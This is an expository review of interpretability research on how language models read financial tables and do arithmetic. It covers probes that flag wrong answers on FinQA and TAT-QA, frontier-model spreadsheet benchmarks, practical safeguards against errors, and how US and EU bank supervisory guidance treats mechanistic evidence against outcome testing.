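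The narrower reading fits the arithmetic evidence well, because the findings about late neurons still held when the format and tool changed. Cell lookup hasn't yet had comparable tests. Its main causal study used one style of synthetic table, and in the closest results, on binding, circuits fail when the question asks about a different item.

### Checking a published circuit

These five checks apply to any claim about how a model reads tables or calculates:

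1. **Held-out prompts.** The researchers should test the circuit on tables they didn't use to find it, and report the results separately for the first, middle and last rows. An average could hide a circuit that works only near the top.

2. **A changed table format.** Replacing "|" with commas or HTML, reordering the columns, paraphrasing the labels and moving the question to the other side of the table all leave the right answer unchanged. If the circuit fails after one of these changes, the claim should be limited to the original format.

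3. **Matched random controls.** The comparison should use equally many components from the same layers. Without a control, the small loss from removing Qwen3-4B's column-alignment heads would have looked like an effect, although removing random heads did more damage. *MechRL* (2026) also replaces a circuit's edges with a random set of the same size, to check that those particular edges matter.

4. **A second method.** Exact patching should confirm any circuit found with gradients, and a claim about learned features should hold for neurons or for a dictionary trained from a different random start. The second search should begin without the first one's results.

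5. **A second model.** It should come from another family and perform the task well. For numbers, it helps to choose one with a different tokeniser, such as a Qwen model after a Llama model.

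## Tracing and detecting errors on financial filings

Company filings are messier than the synthetic prompts used to find most of these circuits, because they mix tables with pages of text and one question can need numbers from both. Only a few studies have examined the internals of models working on financial material. The early studies traced circuits in small, old models. The most useful study tries to detect wrong answers instead.

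### FinQA and TAT-QA

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *FinQA*, collected 8,281 questions that eleven finance professionals wrote about the earnings reports of S&P 500 companies. One question about Garmin asks how the number of shares vested changed from 2005 to 2006, given the average fair value of options. The text of the report gives the total fair value of the vested shares (8,249 and 9,413), and the table gives the average value of an option ($9.48 and $20.01):

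9,413 / 20.01 − 8,249 / 9.48 ≈ 470 − 870 = −400

The model has to take two numbers from the text and two from the table, divide twice and subtract. It also has to infer what the question's author intended. The calculation is debatable, because the options that vested in 2006 were probably granted in earlier years at different values. Two other finance professionals who answered 200 of the questions matched the reference answers only 91% of the time.

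*TAT-QA* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2021) contains 16,552 questions about 182 financial reports, many of which are simpler. One is about the percentage change in Microsoft's gaming revenue between 2018 and 2019. The table shows 11,386 for 2019 and 10,353 for 2018, so the answer is (11,386 − 10,353) / 10,353 = 9.98%. This is the same calculation as the growth of operating income, except that the table has the later year on the left.

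About 62% of FinQA questions need only the table, 23% only the text and 14% both. Division, the operation researchers understand least in transformers, makes up 45% of the operations in the reference solutions. The tables are easier than many in real filings because Chen and colleagues left out any with more than 20 rows or with complex nested headers. The average table has about six rows.

### Circuit studies in GPT-2

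Golgoon, Filom and Kannan (2024), in *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models*, looked for the attention heads that GPT-2 small uses when a prompt asks about possible violations of fair-lending law. Tatsat and Shater (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, studied the same model using unfinished sentences such as "If a company's revenue grows steadily, its stock price will likely", where the right ending is "increase". Neither study involved tables or arithmetic.

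Tatsat and Shater call their method attribution patching, but they describe exact swaps of activations, not estimates from gradients. The corrupted prompt they print differs from the clean one only in its last word, "decrease" instead of "increase". Under the causal rule, all states before that word are identical in the two runs, so swapping them can't change how the model predicts it. The actual experiment must have differed from this description.

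They report that head 7 in layer 10 supported the right answer and head 6 in layer 9 opposed it. Golgoon and colleagues found the same for their lending prompts. Both heads also belong to the circuit that completes names in GPT-2 small, so they are probably not specific to finance.

*Dissecting the Ledger* (Mirajkar, 2025) examined arithmetic errors more directly, using GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and ConvFinQA, a conversational version of FinQA. Patching the residual stream at the numbers had an effect spread across layers 12 to 30, but the largest effect came from patching the last token in layer 46. Mirajkar concludes that the middle layers perform the calculation and layer 46 determines the result.

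However, a late peak at the last token would appear in almost any task, because the state there determines the output. The peak is also tiny, since swapping that state raised the right answer's probability by only 0.0073. GPT-2 XL therefore seems to have given the right answer hardly more probability on the clean prompt than on the corrupted one.

Setting layer 46's contribution to zero lowered the probability of a wrong answer from 5.2% to 1.0%. Mirajkar doesn't report whether the right answer became more likely or what happened when a different layer was zeroed, so this is weak evidence for a "liar circuit" in that layer.

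Mirajkar also trained a probe on layer 46 with artificial questions about revenue and costs. The probe then detected wrong answers to questions about opening and closing share prices with 98% accuracy. Both sets of questions came from templates, so neither had the variety of a real filing.

### Errors in simple addition

Under controlled conditions, a model's internal states can reveal arithmetic errors quite reliably. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B addition problems with two three-digit numbers and read its internal state at the equals sign. In one version of their detector, one probe predicts the first digit the model is about to write, another predicts the correct first digit, and a disagreement signals an error. Most of their detectors were right more than 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

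The researchers checked whether the second probe had simply learned to add. Probes could read the two numbers almost perfectly at layer 5, but the correct sum became readable only in much later layers. A probe that did the addition itself should have succeeded as soon as both numbers were readable.

Detectors trained on bare sums were still about 85% accurate on word problems, as long as the problems needed only addition and the model wrote each step as an equation. When the researchers asked the model to redo the steps that the detectors had correctly flagged as wrong, the model fixed at most 11.8% of them.

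The model is given the right numbers in these sums, and only one operation can go wrong. To answer a question about a filing, it must also choose the numbers and the formula.

### Wrong eight times out of eight

Richard Zhe Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested error detection on about 6,100 FinQA questions and 1,138 from TAT-QA. The models were Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Each received an excerpt from a filing and a question, wrote out its reasoning and ended with a number. The experiment then had three parts:

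1. **Grading.** A program compared the number with the reference answer. It accepted differences of up to 2%, and it treated 13.1% and 0.131, or thousands and millions, as equivalent.
2. **Resampling.** The model answered the same question eight more times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens. If all eight answers matched the first, Wang counted the first answer as confident.
3. **Probing.** A linear probe read the residual stream two thirds of the way through the network, which is layer 21 of 32 in Llama. With h̄ as the average state over all the tokens the model wrote, the estimated chance that the answer is correct is σ(w · h̄ + b), where σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1.

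A wrong answer that survives all eight repetitions is especially dangerous, because asking again won't expose it. Wang compared the probe with cheaper warning signs in the model's output. These were the probabilities of the tokens it wrote, and its own verdict when asked whether its answer was true. The last two columns give the AUROC among confident FinQA answers:

| Model | Accuracy | Confident answers | Wrong among confident answers | Best single output signal | Probe |
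|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 69.9% | 82% | 23% | 0.615 | 0.766 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.1% | 36% | 15% | 0.550 | 0.701 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 68.1% | 72% | 20% | 0.624 | 0.755 |

For Qwen, the probe gives a random wrong answer a higher error score than a random right one 77% of the time. A classifier combining all the output signals reached only 0.54 to 0.65 across the three models.

Llama makes the most errors but seldom repeats them consistently, so disagreement among its resampled answers is a useful sign of error. Across all its answers, agreement between the eight resamples detected errors with an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.76 for the probe. For Qwen, agreement gave only 0.65, while the probe gave 0.79. Resampling also requires eight extra answers per question, whereas the probe adds almost no computation.

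The results on TAT-QA are less certain. The probe beat the best output signal by 0.06 to 0.12, but each model gave only 44 to 74 confident wrong answers, and for two of the three models the difference could be due to chance.

Some of the answers graded wrong may also be right. Wang estimates that 4–6% of the grades are mistaken, including both right answers marked wrong and wrong answers marked right. If the reference answer is faulty, a model that answers the question correctly will probably give the same answer all eight times, so its answer will be counted as confident but wrong. If 2–3% of Qwen's answers were misgraded this way, they would make up more than a tenth of its confident-wrong group.

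### What the probe responds to

Part of the probe's score does not come from what the model learned. Wang trained the same kind of probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights, and it still reached an AUROC of 0.625 in a pilot with 800 questions. This is possible because even a random network's activations carry some information about the words in its input, and some kinds of question are harder than others. The probe's AUROC of 0.77 should therefore be compared with about 0.63 rather than the chance level of 0.5.

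Another probe read the model's state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. It scored 0.70 to 0.73 among confident FinQA answers. Reading the written answer as well added about 0.04 for Qwen and Gemma and almost nothing for Llama. The model can't have made a mistake in its written calculation before it starts writing, so much of the signal may reflect how difficult the question is for the model.

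This would help explain why the probes don't transfer well. Training on FinQA and testing on TAT-QA, or the reverse, lowered the AUROC by 0.07 to 0.16, and the transferred probe usually did worse than the output signals. A probe that has learned which FinQA questions the model tends to get wrong won't necessarily recognise the difficult ones in TAT-QA. A company would therefore need to train its probe on graded answers to its own kind of questions.

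Wang kept all questions about the same document together, in either the training or the test data. Splitting TAT-QA by question raised scores by up to 0.03, because the probe could then learn about documents that also appeared in the test data.

### Lookup errors and calculation errors

To classify the confident-wrong FinQA answers, Wang compared the numbers in the model's written reasoning with those in the reference solution. The examples below come from the income statement, where operating income grew by 14 / 107 = 13.1%. The last two columns show how well the probe and the combined output signals separate each type from confident correct answers:

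| Type of error | Example | Share | Probe | Output signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection: a required number is missing from the reasoning | 24 / 305 = 7.9% | 27–38% | 0.66–0.76 | 0.57–0.69 |
| Computation: the numbers are there, but the result is wrong | 14 / 121 = 11.6% | 38–53% | 0.70–0.74 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Sign: right size, wrong sign | −13.1% | 11–12% | 0.74–0.81 | 0.47–0.61 |
| Scale: wrong by a power of ten that the grader doesn't accept | 131% | 3–4% | 0.72–0.73 | 0.68–0.73 |

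The remaining 4–10% are refusals to answer, which every method detects well.

No experiment has tested whether selection errors arise in the lookup mechanisms and computation errors in the arithmetic neurons. The link is more plausible for selection errors, because if a model miscounts the columns or follows the wrong label, the right number never appears in its reasoning. *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?* (2026) describes such an error in a Gemini model. When asked for a single year-on-year growth figure, the model compared the right periods. When it had to fill in a whole table of indicators, it sometimes took a neighbouring column, such as the opening balance instead of the same period a year earlier. The model could evidently identify the period the calculation needed but didn't always retrieve the figure for it.

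A number can also be missing for other reasons, such as a unit error. Chen and colleagues report a system that had to express a $945.5 million credit facility as a percentage of a $1.4 billion one. It divided by 1,000 instead of 1,400. If a model did this without writing down the 1.4, Wang's method would record a selection error, although the mistake was in the unit.

Computation errors don't correspond well to the arithmetic neurons. In the example, 14 / 121 = 11.6% is correct arithmetic but uses the wrong base. The grader also accepts many answers that contain real arithmetic errors. If a model misses the carry in 412,650 + 305,480 and answers 717,130 instead of 718,130, the answer is off by only 0.14% and passes.

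Another analysis of FinQA errors suggests that the choice of formula is a large part of the problem. *Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning* (2025) describes a system that writes a program and runs it to do the arithmetic. Of 100 errors, 9 came from retrieving the wrong facts and 7 from faulty questions or reference answers. The rest were errors of logic, such as calculating a signed difference where the reference answer gave the absolute one.

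That example also shows that some sign errors may be differences in sign convention. Others could come from reading the right two cells in the wrong order, in which case the fault would lie in matching columns to years.

The output signals detect selection errors better than computation errors. Perhaps this is because the model splits its probability between two numbers when their cells compete, whereas after it chooses a wrong formula, each token in the calculation is still likely given the previous ones. Misplaced attention in the middle layers, which Wang and colleagues linked to wrong answers, might also help flag selection errors.

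A low score from the probe doesn't show which row, formula or step is at fault, because the probe learned only from the labels "correct" and "wrong" and averages over the whole answer. To narrow this down, a researcher could replace the wrong number in the model's reasoning with the right one and let the model continue. If the final answer is then correct, only the retrieval had failed, and the researcher could use patching to look for the heads involved.

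### Reviewing one answer in five

A probe that can't explain an error can still decide which answers a person should check first. Take 1,000 answers from Qwen3-8B to FinQA questions. At an accuracy of 69.9%, about 301 of them are wrong. Suppose a reviewer has time to check 200:

| How the 200 answers are chosen | Share of errors caught | Errors caught | Errors left among the other 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
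| At random | 20% | 60 | 241 |
| By the model's own true-or-false verdict | 37% | 111 | 190 |
| By all output signals combined | 38% | 114 | 187 |
| By the probe | 45% | 135 | 166 |

A reviewer who checks 200 answers could catch at most 200 of the 301 errors, even with a perfect ranking. With the probe's ranking, accuracy rises from 70% to 83% if the reviewer corrects every error found. But 166 of the 800 unchecked answers (21%) are still wrong, so a good probe score doesn't guarantee that an answer is correct.

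The advantage is larger for the confident but wrong answers, about 186 of the 1,000. The probe catches 40% of these, and the model's own verdict catches 23%. For Gemma, the probe catches 44% of all errors, and the combined output signals catch 38%. For Llama, both catch 38%, because its output already reflects its uncertainty.

These figures come from models with 8 to 9 billion parameters that wrote at most 400 tokens per answer, with Qwen's built-in reasoning mode switched off. Wang didn't test larger models, conversations or answers in prose.

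### Detection by type of error

Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, studied prose answers about filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Their detector is a language model with instructions to judge another model's answer, so it doesn't use internal states. To test it, they had a model write false answers of nine kinds and a second check confirm that each really was false. These are some of the detector's miss rates:

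| Kind of false answer | Missed |
|---|---|
| Invented or altered regulation | 5.3% |
| Wrong number | 6.8% |
| Wrong date or period | 11.1% |
| Wrong company, person or other entity | 17.6% |
| Faulty reasoning | 38.2% |
| General misstatements, in the style of an earlier benchmark | 46.8% |

The detector didn't miss errors more often in longer documents. In most categories, it was worse at detecting wrong answers that differed more from the correct one. It could spot a single altered figure more easily than a rewritten explanation.

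The detector correctly labelled 80.2% of answers as true or false, but named the right kind of error only 44.7% of the time. Instructing it to determine first whether an answer was false, and only then what kind of error it contained, raised these figures to 95.6% and 56.1%. The first improvement is less impressive than it looks, because about 89% of the test answers were false. Labelling every answer false would therefore have scored about 89%, higher than the detector's original 80.2%.

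The new detector also receives the correct answer for comparison, which someone asking a model about a filing doesn't have. Without it, a wrong number would probably be much harder to notice. The researchers produced the false answers on purpose, so the miss rates don't measure how often a model makes each kind of mistake on its own.

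## What internal evidence can contribute to relying on a model in finance

Researchers have traced lookup and arithmetic mostly in open-weight models with a few billion parameters. A firm that wants answers from company accounts may well prefer a much larger model that runs on its developer's servers. The value of internal evidence therefore depends on what errors those larger models make and who can inspect their internals.

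### Frontier models on professional spreadsheets

*GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tested 20 model configurations on 70 requests that professionals wrote about complete workbooks and CSV files. The median file has about 3,600 filled cells, compared with 12 in the income statement. The models worked as agents, with Python, spreadsheet tools and up to an hour for each attempt. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, passing 38.3% of attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 30.3%. The median score was 19.3%.

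Strict grading explains part of this. Each request has about 11 criteria on average, and an attempt must meet all of them to pass. A model with an independent 92% chance of meeting each of 11 criteria would pass only 40% of attempts. The professionals also started from workflows in which AI models had failed them, and only six of the 70 tasks concern finance and investing. The scores therefore don't show how often a model misreads an income statement. They date from September 2026, and newer models have been improving quickly. Gemini 4 Argon scored 28 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

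Frontier models do much better on some other business questions. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports scores of 88.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 87.2% for GPT-5.4 on 615 questions. The two benchmarks differ in tasks and scoring, so the gap can't be attributed to spreadsheets alone.

Garre and colleagues examined four failed attempts, and in each the answer left out evidence that was in the file. One task was to list tenancies with usable break clauses or discounts about to end. Muse Spark 1.3 listed six correct tenancies but missed three that were on another tab. In another task, GPT 6 Astra stated that the workbook didn't identify who handled a pending certification, although one tab did. All four agents had Python and still made these omissions. Because the four cases were selected, they can't show how common such omissions are.

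The circuits traced so far explain little about how an agent finds a value across multiple tabs. Qwen3-4B's row-alignment heads help to find a cell in a table that is already in the prompt, but an agent first has to decide which tabs to open and when to stop searching, over as many as 200 turns. If it never opens the tab containing a value, its attention heads can't retrieve that value from the tab.

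### Who can read the activations

Patching, ablation and probing require access to the model's activations. A bank that uses a hosted model receives text, and sometimes token probabilities, so it can't replace a head's output or read the residual stream. Only the developer can, which is why the attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku came from Anthropic.

A firm can get full access to a model's internals by running an open-weight model on its own computers, though that model may be less capable than the best hosted one. The firm would also need graded answers to its own questions, because error probes transfer poorly between datasets. Alternatively, a developer could run a probe on its servers and return a warning score with each answer. The firm would then need evidence of how well that score predicts errors on the firm's own filings.

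A third option is to feed the hosted model's answer to an open model and probe the open model. But this would show how the open model represents the answer, which may have little to do with how the hosted model produced it.

Users of a hosted model can still run a causal test by editing the table. Suppose the model outputs 24 for the growth in operating income. The user changes the cell containing 121 to 141 and asks again. If the answer doesn't change, the model probably didn't use that cell. If changing 329 to 349 raises the answer to 44, the model was reading the costs row. The test needs a few repetitions to rule out random variation, and the edited statement no longer adds up, which might affect a model that checks totals. The test can identify the wrong cell without access to activations, but it can't identify the attention heads that selected the cell.

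### Two ways to get 24

A model can arrive at 24 either by missing the borrow in 121 − 107 or by correctly subtracting the figures for operating costs. The table below compares safeguards by how each one works, since no published experiment seems to have tested them all on the same filings:

| Safeguard | Catches the missed borrow? | Catches the wrong row? | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
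| Running the calculation as code | Yes, by preventing it | No | Wrong year, base or unit |
| Citing each cell with its labels | No | Yes, if someone reads the labels | Wrong formula, missing items |
| Reconciling totals | Yes | Yes | Labels or years swapped throughout |
| Repeated sampling | Only if the error varies | Only if the error varies | Errors the model repeats |
| Human review | If the reviewer recalculates | If the reviewer checks the statement | Errors the reviewer has no time to find |
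| Probe on the activations | It may flag the answer | It may flag the answer | Errors unlike those in its training data |

Along with its result, a program can cite each value it used by printing the labels from the table itself, as in "Operating costs, 2024: 329". A reader who asked about operating income will then see the mistake. Labels that the model writes itself are less reliable, because the model can put the right label beside the wrong value.

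A citation also needs enough context. *SPIRE* (Rainey, Acar and Sezer, 2026) describes a table cell as meaningless without its row and column headers. Its system gives every part of an HTML document an address and uses the document's structure to add the relevant titles and headers to each excerpt. The system produced better citations than methods that split documents into passages, although the tests used general question-answering benchmarks, not filings. A citation to a quarterly statement would need both header levels, such as "Six months ended June 30" and "2024".

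Reconciling totals catches both versions of the error. Revenue rose by 38 and costs by 24, so operating income must have risen by 14. But if the model extracts the whole statement and swaps the labels of the two operating rows, the figures still add up, because 121 + 329 = 450 in either order. The check also misses a swap of the two years in every row. Sometimes the error is in the file itself, as in one GDP.xlsx workbook where a summary total omits a row.

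None of these checks on individual values reveals a missing item. The six tenancies Muse Spark listed were all correct, but the list was incomplete, and correct citations for all six would have made it look more convincing. Garre and colleagues suggest listing every tab and embedded object before answering, then checking the answer against each condition in the request. A few lines of Python can list the tabs and objects.

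Repeated sampling is easy to run on a hosted model, but it misses mistakes that the model makes every time, such as Qwen3-8B's confident wrong answers on FinQA.

Human review can catch any of these errors, including a badly chosen formula, but only if the reviewer has the source and enough time. A reviewer who sees only "329 − 305 = 24" can check the arithmetic but not whether they are the right numbers. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, published a framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of AI. The framework warns that approving outputs in high volumes can undermine oversight, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026).

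A probe can flag some of the mistakes that resampling misses, but it doesn't identify their cause. Patching can show whether an error came from choosing the wrong row or column, but it requires matched prompts and many runs, so it is better for investigating a recurring error than for checking every answer.

### When the model writes a query

If the accounts are in a database, the model can write a query instead of reading the cells:

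`SELECT operating_income FROM accounts WHERE year = 2024`

The database finds the value, but the model still has to match "operating income" in the question to the right name in the schema, the description of the database's tables and columns. As with dataframe code, a query with the wrong name can run without an error.

In *TinySQL*, Harrasse, Quirke and colleagues (2025) studied how models write SQL queries like the one above. They created a synthetic dataset that progresses from basic to advanced SQL and trained models with 33 million to 1 billion parameters on it. They then used edge attribution patching and sparse autoencoders to look for the smallest circuits that support different parts of the task. The logit lens suggested that, across the layers, the models first identify what the question asks for, then resolve the schema, and finally generate the query.

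If larger models work in the same order, a wrong column name would probably arise in the middle stage. Researchers could test this by patching between questions about income and costs at the token where the model starts to write the name. The logit lens alone can't establish the cause.

These models are far smaller than the ones firms use as agents, and company databases can be harder to interpret than synthetic ones. A real schema might contain both reported and adjusted operating income, for example. Still, for a system that answers by writing queries, evidence about schema matching is more relevant than evidence about how a model finds a cell in a serialised table.

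### What supervisors ask for

US bank supervisors revised their main guidance on models in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaces guidance from 2011. It describes two kinds of evidence that are relevant here:

- **Conceptual soundness:** whether the model's design, assumptions and data make sense. Where it is hard to evaluate the theory behind a model, the guidance says that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical.
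- **Outcomes analysis:** how the model's outputs compare with what actually happened. For a question about a filing, the equivalent would be a comparison with verified answers.

Internal evidence could count as an interpretability measure, but the guidance doesn't require such evidence. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI, and therefore the language models discussed here. The guidance isn't binding, and the agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued the same day, says the agencies plan to request information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

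The OCC's November framework covers generative models but creates no new requirements. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists seven factors for rating the risk of a particular use of AI, including explainability, the consequences of a decision and whether the bank can reverse it. The framework also notes that validating a model once may not be enough if its outputs vary or its vendor changes it.

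According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), examiners assessing explainability consider whether the bank can trace an output to a rationale that satisfies its legal duties, such as telling applicants why it refused them credit. A list of attention heads would not help an applicant understand a refusal. For a figure from a filing, the source cells and the formula would be a natural rationale.

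Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) discuss the topic more broadly in *Managing explanations*, published by the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks. They distinguish explainability (why a model gave an output) from interpretability (how its inner workings produced it), and warn that common explanation methods can be unstable or misrepresent the model. One of these methods, which resembles the edited-cell test, finds the smallest change to the input that would alter the decision, such as a higher income on a loan application.

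The paper suggests that supervisors could sometimes allow a model that falls slightly short of explainability standards if it clearly performs better than simpler ones. In return, it proposes safeguards such as repeated stability tests, output monitoring, human oversight and automatic shutdown. A box on language models mentions Anthropic's attribution graphs as a partial view of one model, but the paper doesn't propose that banks produce them. It represents its authors' views and isn't a supervisory standard.

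Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also summarise some European rules. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects on them. This could apply to a refused loan, but usually not to an analyst's question about a company's profit growth. The EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose models includes a form for documenting a model. In 2023 the European Banking Authority advised banks that use machine learning in capital models to avoid unnecessary complexity.

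None of these documents calls for circuit analysis, patching or probes. The US guidance comes closest by mentioning interpretability measures, but a bank could use benchmarking instead. The law firms' accounts of the OCC framework describe testing, monitoring and traceable outputs, but not mechanistic evidence.

### Testing outcomes or knowing the mechanism

The case for relying on outcomes is that a bank mainly needs to know how often the model's answers are wrong. If it checks 300 randomly chosen answers and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1% for questions of the same kind. This check doesn't require the model's weights, and it covers the whole system, including the code and document retrieval. A circuit explains only part of that system, and published circuits can change with the prompt.

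High accuracy on a test sample may not carry over to filings with a different layout. Suppose all 300 test questions ask for the latest year, and all the statements print that year on the right. A model that always chooses the last column would answer every question correctly, but it would fail on filings that print the latest year on the left. Patching could reveal that the model chooses the column by its position and ignores its header, even if every answer in the sample was correct.

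Supporters of mechanistic evidence argue that only knowledge of how a model works can justify claims about untested inputs. Past accuracy predicts future accuracy only if the model keeps working the same way, and a test score doesn't show how it works. The US guidance reflects a similar concern, since it treats conceptual soundness separately from outcomes and advises banks to consider further analysis before extending a model to a new use.

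However, an ordinary test can find the same fault if someone thinks to reverse the columns. Researchers also establish mechanisms by experimenting on a limited set of inputs, so a claim that a head follows labels has to be extrapolated to new inputs, just as a test result does. Knowledge of the mechanism helps most by suggesting which tests to run. For instance, evidence that Qwen3-4B relies on delimiters is a good reason to test wide tables and empty cells.

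When a model processes a steady flow of similar filings, outcome tests currently provide the stronger evidence because they measure errors directly. The case for relying on evidence about the model's mechanisms is stronger when inputs change in unexpected ways, but it requires a more complete account of how the model answers table questions than anyone yet has. Both kinds of evidence may no longer hold after a vendor releases a new version. A bank can rerun its tests, but only the vendor can check whether the old circuit is still there.
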